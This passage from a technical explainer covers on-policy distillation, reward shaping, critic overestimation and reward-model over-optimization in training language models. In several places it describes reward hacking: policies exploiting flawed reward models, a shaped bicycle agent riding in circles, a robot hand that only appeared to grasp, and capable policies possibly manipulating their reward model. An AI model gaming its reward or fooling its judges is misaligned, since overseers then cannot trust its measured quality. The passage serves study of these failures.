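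It is less clear why training produces more loops, because with a discount factor of 0, a token that starts a loop gets no credit for the agreement that comes later. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the loops arise from how the student's text affects the teacher's predictions.

They did find two other weaknesses in the signal. The first is that penalties have no limit, because ln π_T falls toward minus infinity as the teacher's probability approaches zero. The 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages supplied nearly half of the total gradient. The second is that the student rarely learns from large positive advantages. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.0001, the advantage is 8.7, but the student will almost never write that token.

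Their method, TIDE, replaces a negative advantage A with 2(e^(A/2) − 1), which can't fall below −2. Token B's advantage goes from −3.40 to −1.63. TIDE also trains the student directly on tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability and the student a low one, and it skips positions where the two agree. On a 1.7-billion-parameter student, TIDE raised accuracy from 6.9% to about 20% and cut the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

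### Scaling up the teacher's implied reward

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, a paper from February, rewrote the objective so that a student can do better than its teacher. They add and subtract the logarithm of a reference model's probability, which changes nothing. For a whole answer y to a prompt x, the student then maximizes the average of

ln(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − ln(π_S(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

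This is the RLHF objective with β = 1. The first term is the reward, which has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. The second is the usual KL penalty. If the teacher is the reference model after reinforcement learning, the reward is positive for answers that this training made more likely.

Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number λ. The best policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_T(y|x) (π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(λ−1)

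With λ = 1, the optimal student matches the teacher. A larger λ moves the student further in the direction that training moved the teacher. For example, if there are two possible answers and reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of one from 0.5 to 0.8, the student's optimal probability for that answer is 0.85 with λ = 1.25.

In their main test, the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the student was the same model before it. These are the averages over four competition tests:

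| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% |

The student's gain over the teacher is small, but larger than the gain from training the teacher for longer. Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens for which the ratio is too high by accident. Scaling the reward also doesn't make up for a large difference in size between student and teacher. A student with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 23.1% to 25.4% under a teacher that scored 59.7%.

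The same implied reward lets a weak model teach a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. They then rewarded the student with the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability after reinforcement learning to its probability before, and used a KL penalty to keep the student near its starting point. With this reward and penalty, the student's score rose to 63.1%.

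The division removes much of what was already in the small model's probabilities before reinforcement learning and keeps what that training changed. It also lets a developer run the compute-heavy search on a small model and reuse the result on larger ones. The main difficulty is setting the strength of the KL penalty, because the ratio contains the teacher's original reward divided by the β of its training, and nobody can work out either number from the two models alone. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty automatically during training.

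### When the teacher's advice doesn't help

A student can also surpass its teacher if training brings back a reward for the task. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with a reward for summaries that agreed with the article. Their student's summaries became more faithful to the article than those of its much larger teacher. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 adds a reward for the final result to the teacher's signal so that the student can surpass the teacher.

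Even with the two signals added together, the teacher may suggest a step from which it could solve the problem but the student can't. In *When to Follow the Teacher* (October 2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues tested this on 512 answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In each answer they found the position where student and teacher disagreed most, put in the teacher's most probable token, and let the student finish. This turned wrong answers right in 9.6% of cases and right answers wrong in 9.8%.

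Their method weights the teacher's advice by whether it helps. Where distillation raises Σ_a π_T(a|s) ln π_S(a|s), theirs raises

Σ_a π_T(a|s) A(s, a) ln π_S(a|s)

Here A(s, a) is an advantage in the original sense, based on the reward for the task. Suppose the student solves a problem 40% of the time from a certain point. If it would succeed 70% of the time after the teacher's token, the advantage is +0.3 and the student learns to write that token. If 20% of the time, the advantage is −0.2 and the student learns to avoid it.

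Trying every suggested token would take far too many extra answers. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that the results of the student's ordinary answers give an unbiased estimate of the sum. When an answer is better than average, its tokens gain probability, especially those the teacher also favors, and the teacher's alternatives lose some. A worse-than-average answer has the opposite effect.

On AIME 2024, the student started at 14.7%. GRPO raised this to 22.3%, a combination of GRPO and distillation to 25.0%, two versions of ordinary on-policy distillation to 32.1% and 32.6%, and the weighted method to 35.0%. The weighted method was not the best on every test. The paper also proves that a sufficiently small, exact update with this weighting never lowers the average reward. Ordinary distillation lacks this guarantee, even with a better teacher or an added task reward.

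### What the teacher was trained on

On-policy distillation can use the same update as RLHF, but its scores measure how likely the teacher is to write a token, while InstructGPT's reward model learned which answers people preferred. The teacher can give a common mistake a higher probability than an unusual insight.

The student's training objective therefore depends on what the teacher learned from. A teacher trained only on web pages trains its student to write like a web page. If the teacher is a chat assistant trained with RLHF, the student learns the labelers' preferences indirectly. A student of InstructGPT would probably learn to hedge as well, even though no labeler had ranked its answers. To remove the habit, a developer would have to change the teacher or add another reward.

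*Motif 3* reports that during distillation, the developers switched off the programs that grade answers, so that the teachers' probabilities were the only reward. Training could then make a correct solution less likely because the teacher would have written it differently, or make a wrong one more likely because it resembled the teacher's work.

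## What happens when the critic, the reward model or the teacher is wrong

Errors in the critic, the reward model and the teacher affect the policy differently. Some only slow training, while others change what the policy is trained to do. An example with three possible answers to one prompt shows the difference.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the answers are A, B and C, with a true worth to the user of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. The policy starts by choosing each with probability 1/3, so its answers are worth 0.533 on average. It has one adjustable number per answer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities.

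If the reward equals the answer's true worth, the average update to each number is the answer's probability times its advantage. This is 1/3 × (1.0 − 0.533) = 0.156 for A, 0.022 for B and −0.178 for C. Training therefore makes A much more likely, B slightly more likely and C less likely.

Suppose a critic serves as the baseline and predicts 10 instead of 0.533. When the policy writes A, the update to A's number is (1.0 − 10) × 2/3 = −6. When it writes B or C, the update to A's number is +3.13 or +3.33. The average of the three is still 0.156, and the averages for B and C don't change, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the action cancels out of the average. But the updates are now so noisy that it takes about a thousand times as many answers to estimate these averages equally well. So a bad baseline can ruin a short training run, even though it doesn't change the goal.

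A reward model that scores C at 1.5 does change the goal. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β). These are the average true worths that result:

| | Correct reward model | Reward model that scores C at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.305 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

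A weaker penalty helps when the reward model is right and hurts when it is wrong. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on the wrong reward model writes C more than 99% of the time, and a critic would correctly predict a reward close to 1.5.

Finally, suppose the policy copies a teacher that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A perfect copy is worth 0.82, and further copying neither raises nor lowers that. If the teacher had the probabilities of A and C the wrong way round, the student would end at 0.22. That is bad, but much better than 0.007. A student that matches its teacher makes each mistake as often as the teacher does, while a policy trained on a reward concentrates on the mistake with the highest score. (Training on a fixed set of answers can take a student below its teacher's level, through teacher hacking.)

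### Which reward errors are harmless

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. It focuses on reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide the learner.

Shaping can easily go wrong. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that has to move through four places to reach a goal. Every move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward and a move back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = +1 in total, and the bicycle can repeat them forever. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward its goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

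The solution is to charge for the way back. The designer gives each situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3. Going back and forth costs 2 again, as it did before the shaping.

The proof is short. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions are

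(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final situation has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

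The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With it, the best policy's values all become 0, and the learner no longer has to look ahead. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a cart and pole. If only a crash brings a penalty, all other situations look the same until the learner works out which ones lead to a crash. With a potential that falls as the pole tilts, the learner learns at once that tipping is bad.

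A badly chosen potential wastes training time but leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner that receives these extra shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A badly chosen potential is therefore equivalent to a critic with bad starting values, which ordinary rewards can correct.

A reward model's errors are usually not of this kind. All answers to a prompt start from the same situation, so shaping adds the same amount to every answer's total. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same constant, which is as harmless as the shift in InstructGPT's scores. In the three-answer example, the reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C 1.5 too high, and no potential can produce that pattern.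 There is also no reason to expect a trained network to make the same error on every answer, because it has seen much more text like some answers than like others.

### When the actor maximizes its critic

An inaccurate critic can also do more harm than a bad baseline. In the pole-balancing system, the actor learned from the critic's predictions in place of later rewards, so errors in those predictions could bias the actor. The risk is greater in methods that train the actor to choose whatever the critic rates highest.

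*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) studied an actor-critic method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG controls simulated robots, whose actions are continuous numbers such as the force at each joint. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and training shifts the actor's action in the direction that raises this estimate fastest.

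The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, even if the errors average zero. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one estimate is +1 in seven cases out of eight, so the highest estimate averages 0.75. Temporal-difference learning then uses these inflated estimates to train the estimates for earlier situations.

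Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under some basic assumptions, an actor that follows its critic's gradient causes the same bias. They also compared DDPG's predictions with the actual returns on two walking robots and found clear overestimation. In the resulting feedback loop, the critic overrates a bad action, the actor chooses it more often, and the critic's next targets build on the inflated rating.

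Another of their tests compared a fixed policy with one that was learning from the critic. Programs like DDPG compute the critic's training targets with a slowly changing copy of the critic. With a fixed policy, the critic's value estimates settled whether the copy changed slowly or quickly, but they diverged when the copy changed quickly while the policy was also learning.

Their improved method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions in the targets. This can make the estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider that much less harmful, because the actor avoids actions with low ratings and so doesn't spread the error. TD3 also updates the actor only half as often as the critics, and adds a little noise to the action in the target so that the actor can't exploit a narrow peak. These are average returns at the end of training:

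| Simulated robot | DDPG with TD3's network and settings | TD3 without the lower-of-two rule | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,401 | 9,793 | 9,533 |
| Hopper | 1,062 | 1,837 | 3,305 |
| Walker2d | 2,362 | 2,579 | 4,565 |
| Ant | 564 | 850 | 4,185 |

Taking the lower of two value estimates helps greatly on Ant but makes little difference on HalfCheetah, so the harm from overestimation depends heavily on the task.

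A critic that the actor maximizes can therefore do the same damage as a bad reward model for a while, but rewards from the task can correct it. Suppose the critic rates C at 1.5 and each try of C moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward received, which is 0. The estimate falls below A's true worth after four tries and below B's after nine. A frozen reward model would still score C at 1.5 however many times C was tried. Correcting it would take new judgments, which the Pong players in the 2017 experiment also needed.

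### Measuring over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges in 2020. They trained summarizing policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labelers preferred the summaries from lightly optimized policies to those from the starting model. With further optimization, the reward model predicted ever better summaries, but the labelers liked them less. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

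Measuring this effect in detail with human judges would be too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated the scores from this "gold" model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized responses against a smaller model and scored them with the gold model.

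They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n responses and the program keeps the one that the small model scores highest. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from the original policy of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

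Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

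Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could optimize against them for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the reward models, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better. It did not over-optimize faster, which surprised the researchers. They tested only two sizes, though, and warn that a much more capable policy might manipulate its reward model in ways that break these patterns.

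The KL penalty, which InstructGPT also used, kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point it did not improve the gold score. In this setup, its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

### Why quality rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which optimizing an imperfect score can go wrong, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. One is random noise in the scores. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, then a response that scores 1 point higher is only half a point better on average. Quality then improves more slowly than the scores do, but the noise can't make it decline. Gao and colleagues expect a similar effect when a reward model gives higher scores for a feature that accompanies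 good answers without making them better.

Quality can fall once the policy writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. The researchers think this shift away from the training data is mainly responsible for the decline they measured. They did not expect to see the last of the four, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model, because their models weren't capable enough.

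In the three-answer example there was no rise at all, because C was common from the beginning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a wrong reward model can also lead to steady improvement, or to a decline followed by a recovery. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example in which the bad answer starts out rare, with a probability of 2%. If A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the same faulty reward model gives a rise and then a fall:

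| | Average true worth | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.784 | 2% |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.814 | 7% |
| Best policy at β = 0.2 | 0.662 | 30% |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 0.143 | 86% |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which the reward model correctly ranks above B. But C's share also grows throughout training, and eventually C dominates.

A test before training would probably not have caught this, because accuracy on the starting policy's answers is weak evidence of accuracy on the answers that training will make common. On pairs of different answers from the starting policy, the reward model picks the better one 92% of the time, compared with about 72% for InstructGPT's reward models on real comparisons.

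### What later studies add

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined such methods, including DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

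Rubrics don't prevent it either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions and tested it on a different, harder set. Its score on that set peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training measure kept rising to 72%. With science questions, the score fell 22 points from its peak.

Optimizing a flawed score can cause problems even when no network's weights change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case in which a program searched for better prompts. After one change, a measure of how well the model's explanations matched the expected ones rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only because the model now copied their wording. The model was no more precise at finding defects.

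Training can use several reward models and trust the more pessimistic scores, much as TD3 does with its two critics. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments found that this can greatly reduce over-optimization, especially when the labels are noisy. It can't correct a mistake that all the models share, and even models with different pretraining share some mistakes. For example, people who reward confident-sounding answers would probably teach every model to do the same.

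New judgments address the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and going from two to three only 0.41βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that over-optimization decreased with each round, though the improvements leveled off after about three.

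Each new reward model may soon become unreliable, however. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used an expert model in place of human judges. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimized it within 200 training steps in every round, although each update brought the reward model back into line with the expert. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up better, which suggests that the content of feedback can matter as much as its frequency.

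How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a simple rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(ln M, K))

In this reasoning, training is like picking the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Beyond the best of those answers, the data contains no information about which answer is better, and a larger K only gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

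Because of the logarithm, the possible gain grows slowly with more comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million doubles ln M but raises the possible gain by only 41%, even if K grows to match. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The close fit is somewhat surprising, because their theory assumes that knowing the worth of one answer doesn't help predict the worth of any other, which is too pessimistic for a network that generalizes.

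The gold-model studies all measure how far a reward model departs from its judge and treat the judge as correct, so they leave out the judge's own mistakes. If a behavior fools the labelers, as the robot hand did when it only appeared to grasp an object, even a perfect model of their judgments will reward it.

### The four questions, case by case

In the table, "second network" covers whatever helps to train the policy, including a search or a person where there is no such network.

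| Case | Where does the goal come from? | What does the second network predict? | What corrects it during training? | What limits the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, 1983 | A failure signal that the designers wrote | Critic: discounted future failures | Every new step and fall | Exploration, the critic's ability to represent the values, and the failure signal itself |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | Value output: the winner. Search: better move probabilities | Results of new games | The amount of search and play |
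| Atari policy distillation | The game score, through the teacher | Teacher: how strongly it favors each action | Nothing, because the teacher is frozen | The teacher's skill, the student's size and the situations covered |
| TAMER | The trainer's button presses | The trainer's next presses | New presses, while the trainer continues | The trainer's foresight and patience |
| COACH | The trainer's feedback | No network; the trainer estimates the advantage | Only the trainer's own second thoughts | The trainer's judgment |
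| Human preferences, 2017 | Comparisons of short clips | Reward model: which clip people prefer. Critic: future predicted reward | New comparisons for the reward model; new predicted rewards for the critic | What people can see in a clip, and what the policy happens to try |
| InstructGPT | Rankings by labelers following OpenAI's instructions | Reward model: the rankings. Critic: the reward still to come | Nothing for the reward model until the next batch of rankings; new scores for the critic | The reward model's accuracy on new kinds of text |
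| DPO | Comparisons in a fixed dataset | No separate reward model or critic | Nothing beyond the dataset | How well the dataset covers what the policy comes to write |
| Constitutional AI | Written principles, plus human judgments of helpfulness | Reward model: which answer the judges prefer | Nothing until developers collect new judgments | The judge model's reading of the principles |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Programs that check answers and format | No network; group averages replace the critic | New checked answers update the averages | What a program can check, and whether any attempt succeeds |
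| On-policy distillation | Whatever the teacher learned from | Teacher: the probability of each token | Nothing, because the teacher is frozen | The teacher's quality on text that the student wrote |
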